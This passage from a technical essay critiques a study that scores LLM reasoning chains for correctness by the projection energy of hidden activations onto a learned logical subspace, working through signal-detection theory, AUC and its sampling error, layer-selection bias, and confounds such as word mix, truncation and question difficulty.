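so the pooled share is an average of the energies in which longer activations have more weight. It equals the plain mean only if energy and squared length are uncorrelated across tokens, for example because all the activations have the same length. In the three-token chain, the shortest activation has the highest energy, so the pooled share is lower.

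The other condition is that the mean activation is zero, because variance measures squared distance from the mean, while the energy formula uses squared distance from zero. The mean of the three activations is (2, 2.67, 8). Subtracting it gives the floor an explained variance of 0.549, compared with a mean energy of 0.432 and a pooled share of 0.342 for the same activations.

Mean vectors in real models are large, so it is doubtful that Fang and colleagues' results, including their comparison of word categories, can be interpreted as measuring variance. This isn't an objection to using the score as a predictor, which only has to rank chains. The plain mean also has an advantage over the pooled share, because a single activation with a very large norm can't dominate it.

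### When is energy the right measure?

Engineers who work on radar and sonar have studied a similar problem. A receiver records a vector of measurements that contains either noise alone or noise plus a signal, and a detector has to decide which. Friedlander and Scharf (1994), in *Matched subspace detectors*, developed the theory for signals that lie in a known subspace. Kraut, Scharf and McWhorter (2001), in *Adaptive Subspace Detectors*, list four cases, which differ in what the engineer knows beforehand:

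| | Noise level known | Noise level unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Signal direction known** | Projection onto that direction | Cosine of the angle to that direction |
| **Only the subspace known** | Energy in the subspace | Share of energy in the subspace |

Projection energy, the measure in the bottom right cell, is the best choice for detecting a signal of unknown direction within a known subspace when the noise is Gaussian, equally strong in all directions and of unknown level. "Best" means that, at any given false alarm rate, it detects the signal at least as often as any other test whose result is unchanged by rescaling the measurement or by rotating it within the subspace or within the dimensions at right angles to it.

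The measure also has a simple interpretation as a signal-to-noise ratio. Scharf and Kraut, in *Geometries, invariances, and SNR interpretations of matched and adaptive subspace detectors*, show that it carries the same information as a classical F-statistic, which compares the energy per dimension inside and outside the subspace:

$$F = \frac{E/k}{(1-E)/(D-k)}.$$

With 32 of 4,096 dimensions, $F$ is 1 at the random level of 0.008 and about 6.7 at an energy of 0.05.

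The theory also suggests how to combine measurements across a chain's tokens. Suppose that each token has its own unknown noise level, that the signal can point in a different direction for each token, and that the noise is independent between tokens. The likelihood-ratio test then sums $-\log(1-E)$ over the tokens. When $E$ is small, this is almost the same as summing $E$ itself (at $E = 0.05$, the term is 0.0513), which supports using the plain mean. If all tokens had the same noise level, the pooled share would be the right measure instead. Neighbouring tokens are far from independent, but the plain mean is at least a reasonable choice.

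Correctness fits some of the theory's assumptions. Leaving the direction open makes sense because the questions involve different animals and properties and have different answers. Treating the noise level as unknown also makes sense because activations vary so much in length.

The assumption of equal noise in all directions clearly fails. Engineers handle unequal noise by *whitening* the measurements, or rescaling them so that the noise is equally strong in every direction, before they compute the share of energy. If they don't know the noise pattern, they estimate it from recordings without a signal. Kraut and colleagues show that inserting this estimate into the formula still gives a likelihood-ratio test when the noise level is unknown. CCA does something similar when it divides by the spread of each sum, but the energy formula then uses the unscaled activations. Whitening them would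 require an estimate of how all 4,096 coordinates vary together. The 1,000 averaged proofs are too few for this, but the individual tokens of a few hundred chains would supply enough vectors.

A deeper problem is that incorrect chains contain signal too. An incorrect chain mentions Polly, applies rules about wumpuses and ends with a verdict, just as a correct one does, and the subspace seems to respond most to this content. The two kinds of chain may differ in *which* content they have in the subspace rather than in how much. Detecting that difference would require a known direction, as in the top row of the table, and the usual way to find one is to train on labelled chains. The theory also gives no reason to expect more energy in correct chains. A chain that repeats itself and names Polly in every sentence could easily have a higher mean projection energy than one that reaches the answer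 in five short steps.

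## How well does the score separate correct from incorrect chains?

Fang and colleagues tested whether correct chains have more projection energy than incorrect ones, which the formula doesn't guarantee. They scored 500 chains and reported a ROC-AUC of 0.6441. An example with five invented chains shows what this number measures.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

Suppose three correct chains have mean projection energies of 0.12, 0.10 and 0.07, and two incorrect chains have 0.09 and 0.06. Anyone who wants to use these scores to accept some chains and reject others has to set a threshold. Lowering it lets in more chains of both kinds:

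| Accept chains scoring at least | Correct chains accepted | Incorrect chains accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| 0.10 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| 0.09 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.07 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.06 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these rows, with the share of incorrect chains accepted on the horizontal axis and the share of correct chains accepted on the vertical axis. The curve rises vertically to 2/3, stays level until half of the incorrect chains have been accepted, and then rises vertically to 1. The area under it is 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1 = 5/6, or about 0.83.

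Counting pairs gives the same number. Three correct and two incorrect chains make six pairs, and the correct chain scores higher in five of them. In the sixth, the correct chain scores 0.07 and the incorrect one 0.09. The two calculations agree because each correct chain adds to the area a strip one-third high and as wide as the share of incorrect chains it outscores. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained this equivalence to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. It holds for any distribution of scores, with a tied pair counted as half.

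A score unrelated to correctness would have an AUC of 0.5 on average, but predictions based on it could still be right more than half of the time. If every chain got the same score, every pair would be tied and the AUC would be 0.5. But Llama-3.1-8B answered 70.6% of the test questions correctly, so predicting that every chain is correct would be right 70.6% of the time.

An AUC below 0.5 means that incorrect chains tend to score higher than correct ones. The score is still informative, since reversing its sign turns an AUC of 0.3 into 0.7, but knowing to reverse the sign requires labelled chains.

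For comparison, Hanley and McNeil calculated an AUC of 0.89 from one reader's ratings of brain scans from 109 patients.

### The experiment

Fang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer the 500 PrOntoQA test questions without steering. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so each question has one chain. They then computed each chain's mean projection energy at every layer, using the subspaces they had fitted on the 1,000 training questions, and calculated one AUC per layer.

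The AUC was "clearly above 0.5" at most layers and highest in the middle-to-late ones. The peak is reported as around 0.65 in the main text and as 0.6441, at layer 17, in an appendix. The 353 correct and 147 incorrect chains (70.6% accuracy) form 51,891 pairs of one correct and one incorrect chain. At layer 17, the correct chain scored higher in about 33,400 of them.

Each question has only one chain, so every pair contains chains for two different questions. A score that tracked only question difficulty could therefore also exceed 0.5.

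This result comes from one model on one dataset. Fang and colleagues had already fitted subspaces for four other models and for other benchmarks to use in steering, so repeating the measurement on those would have taken little extra work. They also don't report a confidence interval, or the AUC of any other score on the same chains.

The missing comparison matters because a classifier can beat chance without using hidden activations. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained a probe on hidden activations that reached an AUC of 0.81, but a classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracks, reached 0.77 to 0.78. In *PARALLAX* (2026), an audit of hallucination detectors, only three of the results with an AUC above 0.85 were stable under resampling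 and beat a baseline computed from the text by more than 0.05.

Comparing two scores also takes a lot of data. Hanley and McNeil calculate that detecting the difference between AUCs of 0.70 and 0.75 with 80% probability requires 652 positive and 652 negative cases per score. That number assumes a separate sample for each score. Computing both scores on the same chains makes the test more powerful, so the 500 chains might be enough to compare projection energy with, say, chain length, if the gap in AUC isn't tiny.

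### Sampling error

Another 500 questions would have given a somewhat different AUC. Each incorrect chain appears in 353 of the 51,891 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of 0.002, about twelve times too small.

Hanley and McNeil give a formula that takes the overlap into account. If $A$ is the AUC and there are $n_1$ correct and $n_0$ incorrect chains, the standard error is

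$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1 - 1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_0 - 1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}.$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two randomly chosen correct chains both outscore a randomly chosen incorrect one. $Q_2$ is the probability that one correct chain outscores two incorrect ones. Calculating them exactly requires the individual scores, but Hanley and McNeil offer a shortcut based on exponential distributions:

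$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2 - A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1 + A}.$$

The results below come from putting the AUC and accuracy in Fang and colleagues' paper into these formulas, and don't appear in the paper itself. With $A = 0.6441$, $Q_1$ is 0.475 and $Q_2$ is 0.505. The standard error is 0.026, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.69. Normal distributions would give a standard error of 0.027, so the choice of distribution hardly affects the result.

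The width of the interval depends heavily on the size of the smaller group. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested hallucination detectors on 200 trivia questions, of which the small models answered only 5 to 12 correctly, and its intervals were between 0.13 and 0.36 wide. With 147 incorrect chains, the interval for projection energy is 0.10 wide, which is narrow enough to rule out both a strong predictor and a useless one.

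This interval reflects only the variation from which test questions were sampled. It treats the subspace as fixed, although a different set of 1,000 training proofs would have produced a slightly different one. It also doesn't show how the result would change with another model or with sampled rather than greedy chains.

### The best of 32 layers

Fang and colleagues picked layer 17 as the best of 32 layers using the same 500 chains on which they report its AUC. The highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, because the top layer often ranks first partly by chance.

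Luck can't fully explain the best layer's AUC of 0.644, even though that layer was chosen from 32. If the score were unrelated to correctness, the AUC at a single layer would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.028, and the best of 32 independent layers would typically reach 0.56. The observed 0.644 is about five standard deviations above 0.5. By the same calculation, an AUC below roughly 0.56 at any other layer is hard to distinguish from chance. AUCs above 0.5 at many layers don't amount to many independent confirmations, because all the layers score the same chains and each passes most of its residual stream on to the next.

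It is harder to tell how much the selection inflated a real effect. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured this inflation for models of brain recordings. They trained a probe at each internal stage and chose which stage to report either by test score or by score on separate validation data. Choosing by test score raised the result by 0.034 on average, and by 0.191 in the worst of 36 cases. Subtracting 0.034 would lower the projection score to 0.61.

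The inflation may be smaller for language models. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) found that neighbouring layers give similar results, with the top three candidate layers in each model differing by less than 0.015 in partial correlation. In a separate test of the same layers, the results changed by 4.3% on average and 14.1% at most. If adjacent layers are nearly interchangeable, choosing the one with the highest score inflates the result only a little. A drop in AUC of 0.01 or 0.02 therefore seems more plausible for layer 17 than a drop of 0.034, although this is a guess without the AUCs on fresh questions.

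Other researchers avoid the problem by choosing the layer beforehand. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares all 32 layers of a model by cross-validation on the training set. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) chooses the layer using labelled data from other subjects or datasets, which is closer to how someone would use a score on new questions. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) reports correctness predictions for a single preregistered layer.

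Fang and colleagues could easily have done this, because they tuned the steering on a separate set of 500 development questions. Based on that tuning, they steered at layer 16, next to the best layer for prediction. The AUC at layer 16 would therefore be almost free of selection bias, but they give an exact value only for layer 17.

### What an AUC of 0.64 means in practice

Suppose someone wants to use the score to flag chains that are probably wrong, by flagging every chain below some threshold. The AUC alone doesn't determine how well this works, so the calculation needs an assumption about how the scores are distributed. A common one is that the scores of correct and incorrect chains follow two normal distributions with the same variance. If $d$ is the distance between their means in standard deviations, then

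$$A = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.644 corresponds to $d \approx 0.52$, so the average correct chain scores only half a standard deviation higher than the average incorrect one. The two distributions overlap heavily.

The following table, like the rest of this calculation, is based on that assumption and not on Fang and colleagues' measurements. It applies to a test with 353 correct and 147 incorrect chains.

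| Share of correct chains wrongly flagged | Share of incorrect chains caught | Correct chains flagged | Incorrect chains flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 18 | 19 |
| 10% | 22% | 35 | 33 |
| 20% | 37% | 71 | 55 |
| 30% | 50% | 106 | 73 |

A threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the correct chains catches only 22% of the incorrect ones. About half of the flags are wrong, compared with about 71% if chains were flagged at random. Discarding the flagged chains would raise accuracy from 70.6% to 73.6%. The score could therefore help a person decide which chains to check first.

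The score is even less useful for classifying each chain as correct or incorrect. Calling every chain correct gives the right answer for 353 of the 500. Using the score with the best possible threshold would raise this to about 355. Most chains are correct, so "incorrect" is the better guess only when the score is very low, which is the case for about 4% of the chains.

The proportion of wrong flags also depends on how often the model is right. Hanley and McNeil stress that the AUC leaves out both the real mix of cases and how serious each kind of error is. Gemma-2-9B, another model in Fang and colleagues' experiments, answered 87.4% of the PrOntoQA questions correctly. If its chains had the same AUC and the threshold again flagged 10% of the correct ones, about three in four flags would be wrong, because there are fewer incorrect chains to find. A more accurate model therefore needs a better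 score to keep the proportion of wrong flags the same.

### Thresholds and calibration

Two scores with the same AUC can perform very differently at a given threshold. If 29% of the incorrect chains scored below every correct chain and the rest were indistinguishable from correct ones, the AUC would again be 0.644, and a threshold could catch about 42 incorrect chains without flagging any correct ones. If instead 29% of the correct chains scored above all the others and the rest were indistinguishable from incorrect ones, the AUC would still be 0.644, but wrongly flagging 10% of the correct chains would catch only 14% of the incorrect ones.

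The AUC doesn't distinguish these cases because it averages over all thresholds. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* describes it as the mean true positive rate over all possible false positive rates, most of which nobody would choose in practice. The full ROC curve does depend on the shape of the distributions. Fang and colleagues plot it for layer 17 but don't propose a threshold.

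The AUC also doesn't measure calibration. A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the chains it scores at 80% are correct. Mean projection energy isn't meant to be a probability, so a score of 0.05 doesn't mean that a chain has a 5% chance of being correct. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling them all or taking their logarithms wouldn't change it. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) also distinguishes between whether a confidence score's values are calibrated and whether the score ranks cases correctly.

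A score can be well calibrated but separate correct from incorrect chains poorly, or the reverse. In *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of hallucination detectors, the best-calibrated method had an average gap of 0.083 between its corrected probabilities and the observed frequencies, but its AUC was 0.527, barely better than chance. Another method was poorly calibrated but had an AUC of 0.638, almost the same as the projection score's AUC. Because calibration and separation can differ, *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports both calibration error and AUC for its trained probes.

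Fitting a curve that converts projection energy into a probability of correctness requires chains labeled correct or incorrect. Limiting the proportion of correct chains that get flagged also requires labels. One can flag the lowest-scoring tenth of all chains without labels, but then one doesn't know how many of the flagged chains are incorrect.

### In what sense is the score unsupervised?

Fang and colleagues call the result significant because the score is "entirely unsupervised". The score needs no correctness labels, but "entirely" goes too far because fitting the subspace requires reference proofs in two notations. PrOntoQA's generator produces both automatically, but for ProofWriter Fang and colleagues had GPT-5 translate the proofs into symbols, and for most real questions somebody would have to write both versions. *Position* (2026) discusses the same issue in computer vision, where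 human supervision enters supposedly unsupervised models through their data and learning objectives. In practice, someone using the method needs worked solutions instead of correctness labels for the model's own chains.

Fang and colleagues also used correctness labels at the end, to find that layer 17 was the best. They had predicted the direction of the relationship, but they would have needed labels to notice if it was reversed. Choosing one of 32 layers extracts at most five bits of information from the labels, while even a simple linear probe fits 4,096 weights. A few hundred labelled chains would probably be enough to find a good layer, though perhaps not the best one. A user with no labels would have to guess the layer, and should expect the AUC of a typical layer rather than the peak.

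### Why layer 17?

Projection energy predicts correctness best in the middle-to-late layers. Fang and colleagues suggest that this is because alignment between the verbal and symbolic proofs dips mid-network, and deeper layers then bring language and logic back into alignment.

The AUC peaks at layer 17 of 32, barely past the middle, which fits this explanation poorly. If alignment made the score work, the AUC should be highest near the top of the network and also high in the early layers, where alignment is strong too. They place the recovery of alignment in the upper layers, and in one passage in the final ones, so alignment is probably low or only beginning to recover at layer 17.

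Their choice of steering layer supports their account. They shortlisted the eight layers with the highest canonical correlation in the middle-to-upper part of the network, then chose layer 16. The alignment there must have been fairly high compared with many later layers, at least on the training proofs, so the dip may come earlier than the phrase "middle layers" suggests. Computing the correlation between the two curves, which have 32 values each, would be a simple way to check.

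Even a close match would not establish the mechanism. A layer can have a perfect canonical correlation even though its energies don't reflect the content, as in the example with Mip and Polly.

Information about correctness may also be easiest to read somewhat past the middle of a network, for reasons unrelated to symbolic proofs. Subhnil and colleagues used no symbolic proofs, and they chose layers 23 and 24 of 36 after comparing layers by how well a probe predicted whether the final answer was correct.

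## Could the score be tracking something other than correctness?

Correct chains tend to have more projection energy than incorrect ones, but the two groups may also differ in their words, their length and the questions they answer. Any of these differences could produce an AUC of 0.64. The score might still be useful in that case. For example, a score that detected endless loops would find some wrong answers, but detecting loops doesn't require a logical subspace or even hidden activations.

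### The mix of words

Because names and invented nouns tend to have the most energy, a chain with more of them can score higher even if no token's energy depends on whether the reasoning is right. Suppose that every name or invented noun has an energy of 0.08 and every other token has 0.04. If $p$ is the share of names and nouns in a chain, its mean projection energy is

$$S = 0.08\,p + 0.04\,(1-p) = 0.04 + 0.04\,p.$$

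A chain with 40% names and nouns scores 0.056, and a chain with 20% scores 0.048.

A case study from Fang and colleagues shows how this could matter. Without steering, the model reaches the key fact about Polly but continues with irrelevant checks. It writes "we cannot conclude anything about Polly", then repeats "we cannot conclude anything" for many more steps and gives the wrong answer. With steering, it writes that Polly is a shumpus and that shumpuses are not snowy, concludes that Polly is not snowy, and stops.

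The score could be tracking repetition rather than correctness. If a chain has 100 tokens with an average energy of 0.056 followed by 300 looping tokens at 0.04, its mean energy falls to 0.044, even if the first 100 tokens contain a perfect proof.

This explanation depends on the loop having low energy, which nobody has measured. Fang and colleagues' word lists don't include "we", "cannot", "conclude" or "anything". Attention could also carry information about Polly into these tokens. Such filler is common, though. The 500 unsteered chains contain 7,379 instances of "know", "given", "conclude", "think" and "assume", about 15 per chain.

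A simple control would replace each token's energy with the average energy of that word across all the chains, then recompute the AUC. If the AUC stayed near 0.64, word choice would be enough to explain the result. The difference between the actual and the replaced energies would show whether the same words have more energy in correct chains.

Another control is to change whether a text is correct while barely changing its style. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, did this for diffusion language models, which write a program by filling in and revising many positions over several rounds. They made small edits to programs, such as changing `<` to `<=`, and tested the edited versions. In one model, a supervised probe separated passing from failing variants with an AUC of 0.670 on one benchmark and 0.692 on another, so the probe didn't rely only on broad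 differences in style.

Swapping one invented noun for another in a PrOntoQA proof would make a step invalid but keep the proportions of names, nouns and other words the same. The swap would also test whether projection energy responds to validity, which can't be tested with labels based on the final answer.

### Chains that run out of room

Fang and colleagues count chains with no answer within 1,024 tokens as incorrect, but don't report how many there are. If 42 of the 147 incorrect chains ran out of tokens and scored below every correct chain, the AUC would be about 0.64 even if the score were unrelated to correctness in all the others. If the AUC between correct and unfinished chains were only 0.8, about 71 unfinished chains would produce the same overall AUC.

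Unfinished chains could have low energy because many of them are loops. They also never reach a verdict, unlike the proofs used to fit the subspace, so the score might be higher for any chain that reaches one, right or wrong.

Jan Kirin's *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* shows how strongly a token limit can affect the labels. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 60.6% of answers counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens. With 448 tokens, 94.2% were correct, but this percentage leaves out answers that a program couldn't parse, so the two figures have different denominators and aren't directly comparable. Under the original procedure, 747 of the 2,400 answers (31%) were right but counted as wrong.

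Kirin also found that hidden activations can predict which chains will fail to give a readable answer, with an AUC of 0.713 on a logic task. Most of the failed chains had run out of tokens. Kirin used a supervised probe on a different model, but the result shows that such a signal exists and can be at least as strong as the one Fang and colleagues found.

Length could matter among finished chains too. Taking the mean over tokens stops the score from growing automatically with length, but a longer chain may have a different mix of words. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) describes a signal that mostly reflected length. The number of words such as "maybe" and "wait" predicted whether mathematics answers were correct with an AUC of 0.807. After Althoubi subtracted the part of the count that length predicted, the AUC fell to 0.474. Dividing the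 count by length instead only lowered it to 0.611.

Althoubi recommends reporting the truncation rate and a length-only baseline alongside any new signal. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, follow similar advice for another label-free score, the projection of activations onto an uncertainty subspace. They report results with and without a control for length, and they take the projection at the single token that marks the end of the reasoning to avoid averaging over a varying number of tokens.

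For projection energy, the first check could be to remove the unfinished chains and recompute the AUC. The next could be to compare correct and incorrect chains of similar length. Strict matching can discard many examples. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), which compared reasoning questions with factual ones, had only 20 usable examples left after matching the prompts pair by pair. Comparing chains within broad length bands would keep more of the 500.

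### Difficult questions

Since each question has only one chain, a score could reach an AUC above 0.5 merely by separating easy questions from hard ones.

Suppose an easy question has three correct chains and one incorrect one, all with an energy of 0.06. A hard question has one correct chain and three incorrect ones, all with an energy of 0.04. The score can't distinguish correct from incorrect chains within either question. But its AUC across all 16 pairs of a correct and an incorrect chain is 0.75, because the easy question has both the higher energy and most of the correct chains. The *within-question AUC*, which uses only pairs of chains for the same question, is 0.5.

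Hidden activations contain information about difficulty. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had generated anything, so the probes couldn't have been detecting good reasoning. For one small mathematics model, the probe predicted success with an average AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier based on the words of the question and 0.61 for question length alone. For another model, question length did better than the probe (0.73 against 0.68).

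The choice of questions can make the problem worse. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes benchmarks that combine easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training cutoff. A probe for correctness may then learn only to recognise recent dates. The paper's remedy is to add obscure questions about older facts, which the model often gets wrong, and to fit and test the probe only on questions about facts from before the cutoff. The paper also compares the probe with a baseline that uses the question's year, topic, length and keywords, to test whether the activations add information beyond the question's text.

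Joey David's *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* partly controls for difficulty by testing the probe separately on easy and hard mathematics questions. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of 750 easy questions and 32.1% of 750 hard ones. After four tokens of reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.84 overall, 0.77 on the easy questions and 0.72 on the hard ones. Predicting correctness only from whether a question was easy or hard would give an AUC of about 0.77, calculated from the two success rates. Difficulty therefore accounts for much of the overall result, although the probe also predicted correctness within each group.

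David also found that long chains come disproportionately from hard questions, so a test restricted to long chains covers a harder set of questions. The token limit complicates this interpretation too. Generation stopped at 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 chains reached that limit, so some questions that appeared hard may only have needed more tokens.

Difficulty may be a smaller problem in PrOntoQA, because every question has five hops. The majority voting results also suggest this. When Fang and colleagues sampled three chains per question and took the most common answer, accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 70.6% for a single greedy chain. If three independent attempts each had a 70.6% chance of being correct, the majority would be correct 79.2% of the time. Voting would help much less if the model nearly always solved some questions and nearly always failed on others. This is weak evidence,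 since sampled chains may be more accurate than greedy ones, and ignoring chains without an answer could also explain part of the gain.

Even among equally long proofs, the score could depend on whether the answer to the question is "true" or "false". Suppose the model solved 83% of the "true" questions and 59% of the "false" ones, and every chain for a "true" question had more energy than every chain for a "false" one. The AUC would be about 0.65, even though the score would contain no information about correctness beyond the answer to the question. Calculating the AUC separately for the two kinds of question would rule this out.

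Comparing chains for the same question removes differences between questions, such as difficulty. Miglani and colleagues did this with programs, using only problems for which a model had produced both passing and failing attempts. Across six diffusion models, the best within-problem AUCs ranged from about 0.68 to 0.82, so activations can contain information about correctness that isn't just problem difficulty.

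In a further experiment on one of these models, the probe reached 0.842, but the model's token entropy, which measures its uncertainty about each token, reached 0.838. That comparison included only 19 problems, and Miglani and colleagues chose the best layer using the same scores they reported. The probes were also supervised, so the results don't show that projection energy would pass the same test.

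### Answers already in the text

A chain often states its conclusion before the line with the final answer. Kirin found that 871 of 1,557 readable answers to logic questions (56%) had already stated the correct conclusion by that point. A probe on the text before that line may be scoring an answer already stated instead of predicting one.

This matters for the claim that projection energy can show whether a chain is going well before it ends, but not for someone who only wants to check finished chains. Fang and colleagues average over the whole chain, so their result doesn't show how early the signal appears. To find out, one would compute the score from only the opening tokens, before an answer appears.

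Cutting the chain short also requires care. In Kirin's early GSM8K test, the text ended at the final-answer marker or just before the correct number first appeared, whichever came first, so the cutoff depended on the label the probe was supposed to predict. In the logic task, the model sometimes wrote an empty answer template before it started reasoning, so cutting at the template removed the reasoning.

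### A test that controls for most of this

Kirin designed a stricter test for Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. Each logic question gives some facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Kirin sampled four answers per question, excluded those without a readable final answer, and trained a probe on activations from the prompt and the start of the reasoning.

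Kirin chose the cut using a program that detects stated answers, picking the longest opening at which at least 75% of the training responses had not yet stated an answer. This gave 48 tokens. Kirin fixed the detector and all thresholds before generating the data, and did not use correctness labels to choose the cut. The main test included only responses that the detector had not flagged.

On the first set of 599 questions, the probe predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. Predictions from the number of proof steps and the prompt length alone reached 0.686, so the probe's advantage over token probabilities may partly come from tracking these features.

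Kirin therefore generated a second set of 1,164 questions and gave the baseline six facts about each one, including the number of rules and the correct answer. The baseline included the correct answer because the activations already contained information about it. In the first set, a probe trained to predict the model's eventual answer picked the correct option for 69.7% of the chains that turned out wrong.

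| Predictor on the second set | AUC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 |
| Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 |
| Hidden activations | 0.683 |
| All of these together | 0.734 |

The gain from adding the activations shrank to about 0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Part of the difference from the first set comes from a fix to the method. The earlier combined probe had compressed 24,576 activation values together with a handful of simple features, which almost erased the simple features. A comparison can therefore favour hidden activations by accident even if it includes the right baseline.

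In 73 held-out pairs of correct and incorrect answers to the same question, the probe ranked the correct answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline. The probe's score therefore reflected more than the question's difficulty. When Kirin scored all 237 available pairs, the figure was 71%.

But much of this signal depended on timing. In 185 of the 237 pairs, the incorrect chain stated its final answer earlier than the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly, but only 52% of the rest. The probe seems to have detected chains that were about to give an answer too early, which is related to correctness but much narrower than sound logic.

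Most of the same information was in the text. On the held-out pairs, a classifier based on word and character patterns scored 75%, and DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned to read the text, scored 72%. DeBERTa also matched the probe on the first set under the original labels, but its score fell to 0.523 when Kirin relabelled each chain by its first final answer instead of its last.

The within-question result hasn't clearly replicated elsewhere. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57% on a related model, and both intervals include chance. Kirin's positive evidence therefore comes from one model and one type of logic question.

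Kirin also tested the probes on practical decisions. For *abstention*, where the model may decline to answer, the probe could use all the text before the final-answer line. When the model declined 30% of the time, accuracy on the remaining answers was 92.6% with the probe and 88.4% with surface features such as length and token probabilities. Adding the 48-token probe gave no measurable improvement over a baseline that used the agreement among four finished answers, their length and token probabilities, and the question features.

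In a reranking test, a probe on complete answers chose one of four answers to each question. On the 39 questions that had both correct and incorrect answers, it chose a correct one 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector based on length and formatting was correct on 35. For 26 of the 39 questions, avoiding the unreadable answer was enough to guarantee a correct choice. When Kirin used only readable answers, the probe was correct on 27 of 32 questions, compared with 24 for the simple selector and about 21 expected by chance. The probe's advantage over the simple selector was too small to establish with so few questions.

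### Which controls are missing for projection energy?

Fang and colleagues compared their subspace with random directions when they steered the model, but not when they predicted correctness. They have released their code and data, and the original chains are easy to regenerate because they were decoded greedily. Most of the missing controls therefore need no new questions or sampled chains.

| Control | Explanation it tests | Possible with the existing data? |
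|---|---|---|
| Random 32-dimensional subspaces | Any subspace would work | Yes |
| High-variance subspaces with similar energy | Any direction with large activations would work | Yes |
| Subspaces fitted on mismatched proofs | The match between verbal and symbolic proofs is irrelevant | Yes |
| Average energy of each word | Word mix | Yes |
| Finished chains of similar length | Truncation and length | Yes, with fewer chains |
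| Question features and separate AUCs for "true" and "false" | Difficulty and the correct answer | Yes |
| Only the opening tokens | Answers already in the text | Yes |
| Several chains per question | All differences between questions | Only with sampled chains |

For the random control, one could draw 1,000 random 32-dimensional subspaces and compute each one's AUC at layer 17. There is no reason to expect a random subspace to favour correct chains, so one would count how many of the AUCs are at least as far from 0.5 as 0.644 is, in either direction. A single draw wouldn't be enough, because some subspaces will do better than others by luck.

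Even if the learned subspace predicted correctness better than random subspaces, that would be weak evidence that it represents logic. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes about its own random control that a random subspace contains only a small share of the activations' squared length, while a learned one may contain much more. The comparison then can't separate the effect of what the subspace represents from the effect of how large a share it contains.

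One of Kirin's checks shows that a random direction can be a misleading baseline. A direction that separated correct from incorrect continuations had 0.018 of its squared length in a certain subspace, slightly more than the 0.014 expected for a random direction. But directions fitted to shuffled labels averaged 0.023, so the excess was not evidence that the subspace is related to correctness.

A fairer comparison would use the 32 directions in which the verbal proofs vary most, as well as random subspaces with the same average energy as the logical one. Another control would pair each verbal proof with the symbolic proof of a different question and repeat the CCA. This keeps the activations, the compression and the number of directions the same but destroys the relationship the method is meant to find. If the resulting subspaces predicted correctness as well as the original, the score wouldn't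 depend on anything the verbal and symbolic versions of a proof share.

A within-question test needs both correct and incorrect chains for the same question, which one greedy chain can't provide. Fang and colleagues sampled three chains per question for majority voting, and if they kept the text, they could run it through the model again to compute the energies. The gain from voting suggests that the three chains often disagreed. Kirin's 43 questions with held-out pairs gave an interval of about ±0.10 around the within-question AUC. If the data were similarly noisy, about 110 such questions would be enough to distinguish an AUC of 0.56 from chance.

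## How does it compare with other ways of reading correctness from hidden states?

Researchers have computed many other scores from hidden activations. Some, like mean projection energy, need no labels. Others come from probes trained on chains or answers labelled correct or incorrect. Several have been tested on Llama-3.1-8B or a model derived from it, which makes their results easier to compare, although the tasks still vary.

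### Subspaces found without proof pairs

HaloScope is the closest forerunner. Du and colleagues designed it to detect hallucinations, meaning untrue answers, using a large pool of unlabelled answers to short questions. They take the activation at the last token of each answer, subtract the pool's mean, and find the directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$ in which the activations vary most. The score of answer $i$ is

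$$\zeta_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sigma_j \,(v_j^{\top} f_i)^2,$$

where $f_i$ is the centred activation and $\sigma_j$ is larger for directions with more variation.

Du and colleagues' score squares the projection, so it ignores the sign, as projection energy does. Unlike projection energy, it subtracts the mean and doesn't divide by the activation's squared length. A high score means an answer is probably *untrue*. Du and colleagues reason that most answers are true, so the untrue ones should lie farther from the centre. Fang and colleagues, by contrast, expect more energy in correct chains.

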